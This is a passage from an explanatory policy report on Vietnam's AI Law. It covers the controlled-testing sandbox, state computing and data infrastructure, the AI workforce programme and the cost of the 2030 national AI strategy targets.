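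- **Data:** Decree 169/2025, published as Chính phủ's *Quy định hoạt động khoa học, công nghệ, đổi mới sáng tạo* (2025), provides for controlled testing in the field of data. The Minister of Public Security proposed it.
- **Hanoi:** The city has allowed tests under the 2026 Capital Law and a city council resolution of 2 June.
- **Ho Chi Minh City:** A draft resolution would give companies temporary access to state data, laboratories and other public assets for their tests, according to VnExpress' *Doanh nghiệp TP HCM có thể được tiếp cận nguồn lực công* (2026). It would also cover exemption from liability for damage, as Dân trí's *TPHCM xem xét các điều kiện được áp dụng thử nghiệm* (2026) reported.

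A bank that wants to test an AI credit model may therefore have to ask several agencies which rules apply. A single certificate covering the overlapping regimes would help, but it is unclear whether Decree 142 allows this.

The role of the Ministry of Public Security is a more serious concern. Level 3 can cover health, education and other services that rely on sensitive data, where AI could be especially useful. A security ministry is better placed to judge whether hackers could steal patient records than whether an AI medical assistant helps patients. It would also take the blame for a leak but get little credit for a successful product, which gives it a reason to refuse or delay.

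A practical argument for the arrangement is that the ministry also proposed the decree that implements the Personal Data Protection Law, so an applicant can raise privacy questions with the authority that knows those rules best. For health tests, a sensible compromise would be for the Ministry of Public Security to check data security and the Ministry of Health to judge medical benefit and risk. Article 21 already requires the approving agency to coordinate with other relevant agencies.

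The Government's position, as Tú stated it, is that taking part in the sandbox does not automatically give a company the right to deploy its system. This is partly justified, because a six-month test in one hospital cannot show that a product is safe in every hospital. But it also means a company cannot know before the test what it will gain from a good result. The authority could reduce this uncertainty by agreeing in advance which results would count towards a conformity assessment.

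Ho Chi Minh City's plan goes somewhat further on this point. The city wants its sandbox to help bring successful solutions into use, according to Báo Tin tức và Dân tộc's *TP Hồ Chí Minh xây dựng cơ chế thử nghiệm công nghệ* (2026). But the plan was still a draft in late November.

### Has anyone used it?

It is unclear whether any authority had issued a certificate under Decree 142 by December 2026. An authority could have issued one without announcing it. Hanoi's decisions show that Vietnamese authorities do approve controlled tests, but those decisions were made under the Capital Law, and it is unclear whether any of them involve AI.

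Low use so far would not prove that the sandbox has failed, because the AI portal has been open for little more than three months and few companies yet need relief from the heavier duties. Demand could grow from mid-February 2027, when the grace period for newly launched high-risk systems ends.

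## Who will provide the computing power, data and skilled people?

The AI Law makes the state responsible for public computing, shared data and training, but companies own most of the large AI facilities announced so far. The Government has set detailed targets for 2030, and it is unclear who will pay to meet most of them.

Computing power is Vietnam's weakest point. The consultancy Oxford Insights scores governments on how well they can use, promote and govern AI. Vietnam scored 88.05 for governance but only 10.66 for computing capacity in the 2025 index, according to *越南人工智能产业报告* (2026), a Chinese report on Vietnam's AI industry. Vietnam ranked 45th in the world and fifth in Southeast Asia.

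### What the state has to build

Article 16 requires the state to provide AI infrastructure as a public service to researchers, government bodies and innovative startups. This infrastructure includes:

- computing capacity and shared data
- platforms for training and testing models
- foundation models, which developers can adapt to many tasks, and other general-purpose models
- large language models for Vietnamese and ethnic minority languages

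Public money makes most sense for the minority-language models. A company can hope to sell a good Vietnamese model to banks, shops and ministries, but a model for a language with a few hundred thousand speakers may have too few customers to cover the cost of collecting text and speech.

Article 16 also includes computers owned by companies and social organisations in the national infrastructure, and calls for all of them to work as one connected system. The national AI strategy of August 2026 includes plans for a platform to coordinate computing capacity, according to Việt Nam News' *Việt Nam targets ASEAN AI hub status by 2030* (2026). The platform could let a startup with no machines of its own run its work on a university's idle ones.

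### How firms get access

According to VCI Legal, Decree 142 lets firms register to use shared AI models on the national infrastructure. It also encourages them to share open or commercial data through the central portal, and rewards those that do with bandwidth and computing capacity.

A translation company, for example, could share 100,000 Vietnamese-Khmer sentence pairs for other developers to use and receive computing time to train its next model. This would suit a firm with good data but little cash. But the company would also be helping its competitors, so it would need to know in advance how much computing time it would get. VCI Legal's summary gives no rate for exchanging data for computing time, and it is unclear whether any firm has made such a trade.

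Article 16 and the summary both leave unclear whether private data centres must join the common network. The summary mentions rewards for sharing data and no penalty for refusing, which suggests the system is voluntary, but data centre owners should check the technical standards before relying on that reading.

### What is running and what is only planned

MoST plans to develop a national high-performance computing centre for AI between 2026 and 2035. VietNamNet reported an estimated total budget of VND 7.5 trillion (about $290 million), or about $29 million a year if spread evenly. It is unclear whether construction has begun.

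Companies have moved faster, though their largest projects are the least certain. Viettel, a military-owned telecoms group, started running the country's first Nvidia DGX B200 system in February 2026, according to VOV's *Viettel launches Vietnam's first Nvidia DGX B200 supercomputer for AI development* (2026). The system has eight graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing. Viettel can use it to adapt existing models or train small ones, but developers of the largest models use many thousands of such chips.

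Viettel also has a 140-megawatt data centre project in Ho Chi Minh City, Tuoi Tre News reported. The technology company CMC has launched a $250 million project there, according to VietNamNet. In February 2026 the Abu Dhabi company G42 signed a framework agreement with Vietnam's FPT Corporation and Viet Thai Group to build AI infrastructure, according to Vietstock's *G42 and Vietnamese consortium to build national AI infrastructure* (2026).

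| Facility | Owner or sponsor | Size or cost | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGX B200 system, Hoa Lac, Hanoi | Viettel | 8 GPUs | Running since February 2026 |
| Data centre, Ho Chi Minh City | Viettel | 140 MW | Announced; unclear how much is running |
| Data centre, Saigon Hi-Tech Park | CMC | $250 million | Announced; unclear whether it is running |
| National AI infrastructure project | G42, FPT and Viet Thai Group | Unclear | Framework agreement |
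| National high-performance computing centre | MoST | VND 7.5 trillion | Planned for 2026–2035 |

Vietnam has 41 working data centres with a combined capacity of about 221 megawatts, according to Tuoi Tre News. These centres also host websites, company records and other ordinary services, so only part of that capacity is available for AI.

A startup that needs computing power in December 2026 will therefore probably have to rent it from a company. The state has yet to set prices for the public service in Article 16, so it is not yet clear whether that service will be cheaper.

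### The National Database for AI

Under Article 17, the state is to build and run a National Database for AI at the National Data Center. It is meant to hold data for training, testing and evaluating AI. It is separate from the similarly named database in Article 8, which is a register of AI systems.

The National Database for AI will contain open data, conditionally open data and commercial data. The law does not define these categories. Going by their names, anyone might download government forms, approved researchers might use anonymised hospital statistics, and developers might pay for detailed maps.

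Ministries and local governments must connect their AI databases to the national one. Companies and individuals share theirs only by agreement. The Prime Minister is also to list priority datasets, including data in Vietnamese and minority languages and data on health, education, farming and transport. It is unclear whether this list exists yet.

The Ministry of Public Security runs the data centre's infrastructure and security, while MoST sets standards for AI data. This division follows each ministry's expertise, but it could slow the release of useful data. For example, medical images might meet all of MoST's quality standards, but the Ministry of Public Security could still withhold them because it considers them too sensitive. The two ministries could avoid many disputes by agreeing in advance which kinds of data to release and how to anonymise them.

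The Government launched National Data Center No. 1 on 18 August 2025, but work to combine the country's databases is less far along. VietnamPlus' *PM approves national data strategy to drive digital government* reported that the Government wants every national and sectoral database in one system by 2030. It is unclear whether AI developers can use any of the data yet.

The National Data Strategy, which the Government approved in July 2026 as Decision 1308, gives officials more reason to cooperate because it makes the heads of public bodies answerable for results in creating, standardising, connecting and sharing data (Vietnamese government, 2026). The strategy also aims to support at least 150 Vietnamese AI products and services and 1,000 companies that specialise in data technology and AI, according to Vietstock's *National Data Strategy approved to drive AI, digital economy development*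 (2026).

### Which technology should Vietnam build itself?

Article 18 gives priority to "core" AI technology, which covers general-purpose models, language models for Vietnamese and minority languages, high-performance computing, and chips. The article also promotes open-source code and favours technology that uses few resources and is easy to deploy in Vietnam. Organisations that develop core technology are entitled to preferential policies under other laws.

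Some of these goals are much harder than others. James Kang, a computer scientist at RMIT University Vietnam, told Tuoi Tre News that the country is unlikely to compete with the United States or China in general-purpose models or to control the supply of advanced chips. He suggested building an advantage in energy instead, because data centres need a lot of electricity.

Vietnam's research spending supports Kang's caution. The country spent 0.42% of GDP on all research and development in 2021, according to a UNESCO figure cited in *越南人工智能产业报告*. The report forecasts that near-term progress will come from Vietnamese-language models, industry-specific products and applied engineering.

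Vietnam could reasonably apply Article 18 by adapting open models to Vietnamese needs and spending research money on the languages and data that foreign developers neglect. Building a general-purpose model from scratch would cost far more, and Vietnamese firms might still prefer a stronger foreign one. One reason to train some models in Vietnam anyway is that engineers learn skills they cannot get by using someone else's product, though they can learn many of those skills on smaller models.

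### The duty to use national infrastructure

Article 16(5) requires "important" AI applications in essential sectors to run on national AI infrastructure if they appear on a list from the Prime Minister. It is unclear whether the Prime Minister has issued this list. The list is separate from the list of high-risk systems in Decision 33, so a high-risk system does not automatically have to move to national infrastructure.

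The main argument for the duty is that it would give Vietnam more control over the AI it relies on. If a hospital network depends on AI that runs abroad, a trade dispute, a damaged undersea cable or a supplier's decision to leave Vietnam could interrupt care. Vietnamese authorities would also find it harder to inspect the system after an accident. Moving the system to national infrastructure would reduce these risks, and the guaranteed customers could help data centre owners raise money.

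But even computing systems located in Vietnam rely on foreign companies. Viettel's system uses Nvidia chips, and a foreign company is a partner in the infrastructure project with FPT. Ali Al Amine, G42's chief commercial officer, argued that the project would let Vietnam use AI "while maintaining data sovereignty and digital independence". FPT's chairman, Truong Gia Binh, acknowledged that Vietnam cannot advance alone, VCCI (2026) reported. The agreement can give Vietnam more control over its data, but the country would still need foreign chips.

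Cost is the most immediate objection. Entrepreneur's *Vietnam Seeks Sovereign AI; Nvidia Says the Country Needs More GPUs* reports that Nvidia has said Vietnam needs more GPUs. If the Prime Minister lists many applications before enough capacity exists, hospitals and other users could face higher prices or have to wait. Startups would also compete with them for the same machines.

Another risk is that users get locked in to one supplier. A hospital that has to use one data centre, for example, cannot easily leave if the price rises or the service gets worse. Article 16 reduces this risk by counting company facilities as national infrastructure, so users may have several suppliers. This will help only if the technical standards let users move their data and software between suppliers. Concentrating essential services in a few centres would also make each failure or cyberattack more damaging.

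Foreign providers face the most uncertainty. Suppose a Singapore company runs a medical AI system for Vietnamese hospitals from its own servers. If the Prime Minister listed the system, the company would have to move it, find a Vietnamese partner or leave the market. Article 16 does not explicitly require infrastructure to be Vietnamese-owned, so a foreign-owned data centre in Vietnam might qualify.

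The Government removed a requirement for local operations from Decree 142 before signing it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines concerning local operations requirement in decree implementing Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Foreign providers of high-risk systems that need outside certification must still have a commercial presence or an authorised representative in Vietnam. Tilleke & Gibbins wrote that the decree does not make clear how this rule applies to services supplied across borders.

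The duty is easiest to justify for a short list of systems whose failure would endanger lives or stop an essential public service. The Prime Minister could limit the harm by accepting any data centre that meets published standards and giving users time to move.

### The AI workforce programme

Article 23 requires the state to run a national programme to train AI workers. Deputy Prime Minister Le Tien Chau approved it on 11 August 2026 as Decision 1528. The table lists the programme's main targets for 2030, taken from Báo Đầu tư's *Chính phủ phê duyệt Chương trình quốc gia phát triển nhân lực* (2026) and VNA's *National programme on AI human resources development approved* (2026).

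| Group | Target for 2030 |
|---|---|
| School pupils | At least 80% learn basic AI knowledge and skills |
| University students | 100% learn to use AI safely and effectively |
| Vocational students | At least 80% do so |
| Public employees | At least 90% receive training, and 100% in education |
| Teachers, lecturers and education managers | At least 100,000 receive intensive training |
| Workers in general | At least 10 million gain or update basic AI skills |
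| People with degrees | At least 50,000 can apply AI in key sectors |
| Highly qualified AI specialists | At least 10,000, including 1,500 who can lead work on core technology |

The programme also calls for at least 10 advanced centres for AI training and research, and at least 25 universities to serve as hubs. It prioritises workers at risk from automation, learners in disadvantaged areas, people with disabilities and women in technology.

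Article 23 of the law makes basic AI content, computational thinking, digital skills and technology ethics part of the compulsory school curriculum, but the programme's target is to reach only 80% of pupils by 2030. The difference may reflect how long it takes to train teachers and equip remote schools. Until those schools catch up, some pupils will have no one to teach them this part of the curriculum.

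To meet the targets by the end of 2030, Vietnam has to train about 2,300 highly qualified specialists and 2.3 million workers with basic skills each year. A short online course could teach millions of people the basics, but the 10,000 specialists will be harder to train because they need years of study and experienced supervisors.

Students want to study AI. Báo Đầu tư reported that the cut-off score for an AI degree reached the maximum of 30 out of 30 in 2026. If universities are turning away strong applicants, Vietnam could train more specialists by adding places and lecturers, with less need to persuade school leavers to apply.

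### Money, scholarships and experts

Article 23 requires the programme to include policies on scholarships and on attracting and rewarding experts. VNA's summary of Decision 1528 does not give the programme's budget, the number of scholarships or the salaries for recruits. It is also unclear whether the programme offers experts any tax relief of its own.

The older Resolution 198/2025/QH15, which also provides the tax exemption for startups, exempts scientists and experts from personal income tax for two years on what they earn at innovative startups and research and development centres. They then pay half the usual tax for four years. This helps a startup compete for an engineer who already has a good salary elsewhere, but the engineer still needs laboratories, computing power and colleagues.

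Vietnamese experts abroad are one possible source of recruits. VNA reported that networks of overseas Vietnamese experts and intellectuals have nearly 2,000 members, though only some work on AI. *Gov't approves National AI Strategy* (Kim Loan, 2026) reports that the strategy also plans exchanges for postgraduate researchers, engineers and scientists. Exchanges may be easier to arrange than permanent moves, since an expert can supervise students in Vietnam without giving up a job abroad.

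### Do the targets match the shortage?

Vietnamese businesses name money and skills as their main obstacles to adopting AI. VietNamNet reported that 46.7% cited financial difficulties and 43.7% a lack of skilled AI professionals.

These percentages are a reason to train more people, but they do not show how many specialists Vietnam lacks. A factory that cannot find someone to install an AI inspection system needs different skills from a laboratory that trains language models. The programme would be easier to judge if the education ministry published vacancies by occupation and region beside each training target.

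The figures also suggest that training alone will not be enough. A firm that cannot afford computing power or software may have no work for a new AI engineer. If jobs do not grow with the number of graduates, the best may leave for better-paid work abroad.

### What does the 2026 strategy promise by 2030?

Article 19 requires a national AI strategy with indicators and a way to measure them. The Government approved it on 28 August as Decision 1671. It has 32 targets and 97 tasks, and each task is to have a responsible body, an expected output and a timetable, according to Việt Nam News. By 2030, Vietnam is to have:

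- an AI economy worth about 6% of GDP and $5 billion a year in AI exports
- labour productivity 10–15% higher in sectors that use AI
- at least five shared national AI platforms, eight Vietnamese-language models and 10 Vietnamese AI brands
- about 560 EFLOPS of computing capacity and 500 megawatts of electricity to run it
- the 10,000 specialists, 50,000 graduates and 10 million workers in the workforce programme, plus 500,000 workers trained to deploy and operate AI

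The strategy also sets a target for all public employees to use AI at work every week. But the workforce programme's target is to train only 90% of them, so some could have to use AI without training. A clerk who does not know that chatbots can invent legal rules is a risk to the public, so ministries should train staff before they enforce the weekly target.

The target of 6% of GDP is hard to interpret without a definition of the "AI economy". Vietnam's GDP is about $500 billion, so 6% would be about $30 billion. VietNamNet reported a forecast of $1.6 billion for the country's AI market in 2030, while VCCI (2025) reported one of $120–130 billion for its AI economy in 2040. These forecasts probably measure different things. A narrow measure might count only sales of AI software, while a broad one might include much of the output of a factory that uses AI. The Government needs to publish its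 method before 2030, or it could meet the target by changing what it counts.

### Can Vietnam pay for the computing target?

One EFLOPS is a billion billion calculations per second. The strategy's target is 560 EFLOPS in the BF16 number format, or 1,100 EFLOPS in FP8, a less precise format that lets the same chips work about twice as fast.

A draft of the strategy had a goal of "producing 250,000 GPUs", according to Việt Nam News' *AI expected to contribute 6% of Việt Nam's GDP by 2030*. The final target seems to describe about the same amount of computing. An Nvidia B200 chip, the type in Viettel's system, provides about 0.00225 EFLOPS in BF16, so 250,000 of them, or about 31,000 systems like Viettel's, would provide about 560 EFLOPS. This similarity suggests that the draft meant installing GPUs, which is far more realistic than manufacturing them.

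At an assumed price of $30,000 each, 250,000 chips would cost $7.5 billion, not counting buildings, networks and electricity. The estimated budget for the national computing centre would cover fewer than 10,000 chips, about 4% of the target. The VND 30 trillion once planned for the AI fund would have covered less than a sixth of the target.

The strategy sets a target for annual AI investment of 1–1.5% of GDP, which would be about $5–7.5 billion at today's GDP. If Vietnam reached that level, it could afford the chips over several years. But the target is for the country's investment and does not commit the state to spend the money. Kim Loan's summary describes funding through state orders, assigned tasks, bidding, public-private partnerships and international investment funds, but gives no amount. It also mentions studying interest-rate support and tax incentives.

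Companies will therefore have to supply most of the computing power, and they will build it only if they expect enough customers. Electricity supply could also hold them back. The target of 500 megawatts for AI is more than twice the current capacity of all Vietnam's data centres, and VietNamNet lists inadequate high-capacity power supply among the country's main obstacles to AI.

The workforce targets depend more directly on the state, because public universities and schools cannot recover most of the cost from customers. Companies may train their own engineers, but they have little reason to pay for teachers in remote schools or courses for workers they do not employ. For these teachers and workers, the 2027 budgets of the education ministry and the provinces will matter more than the strategy's investment target.
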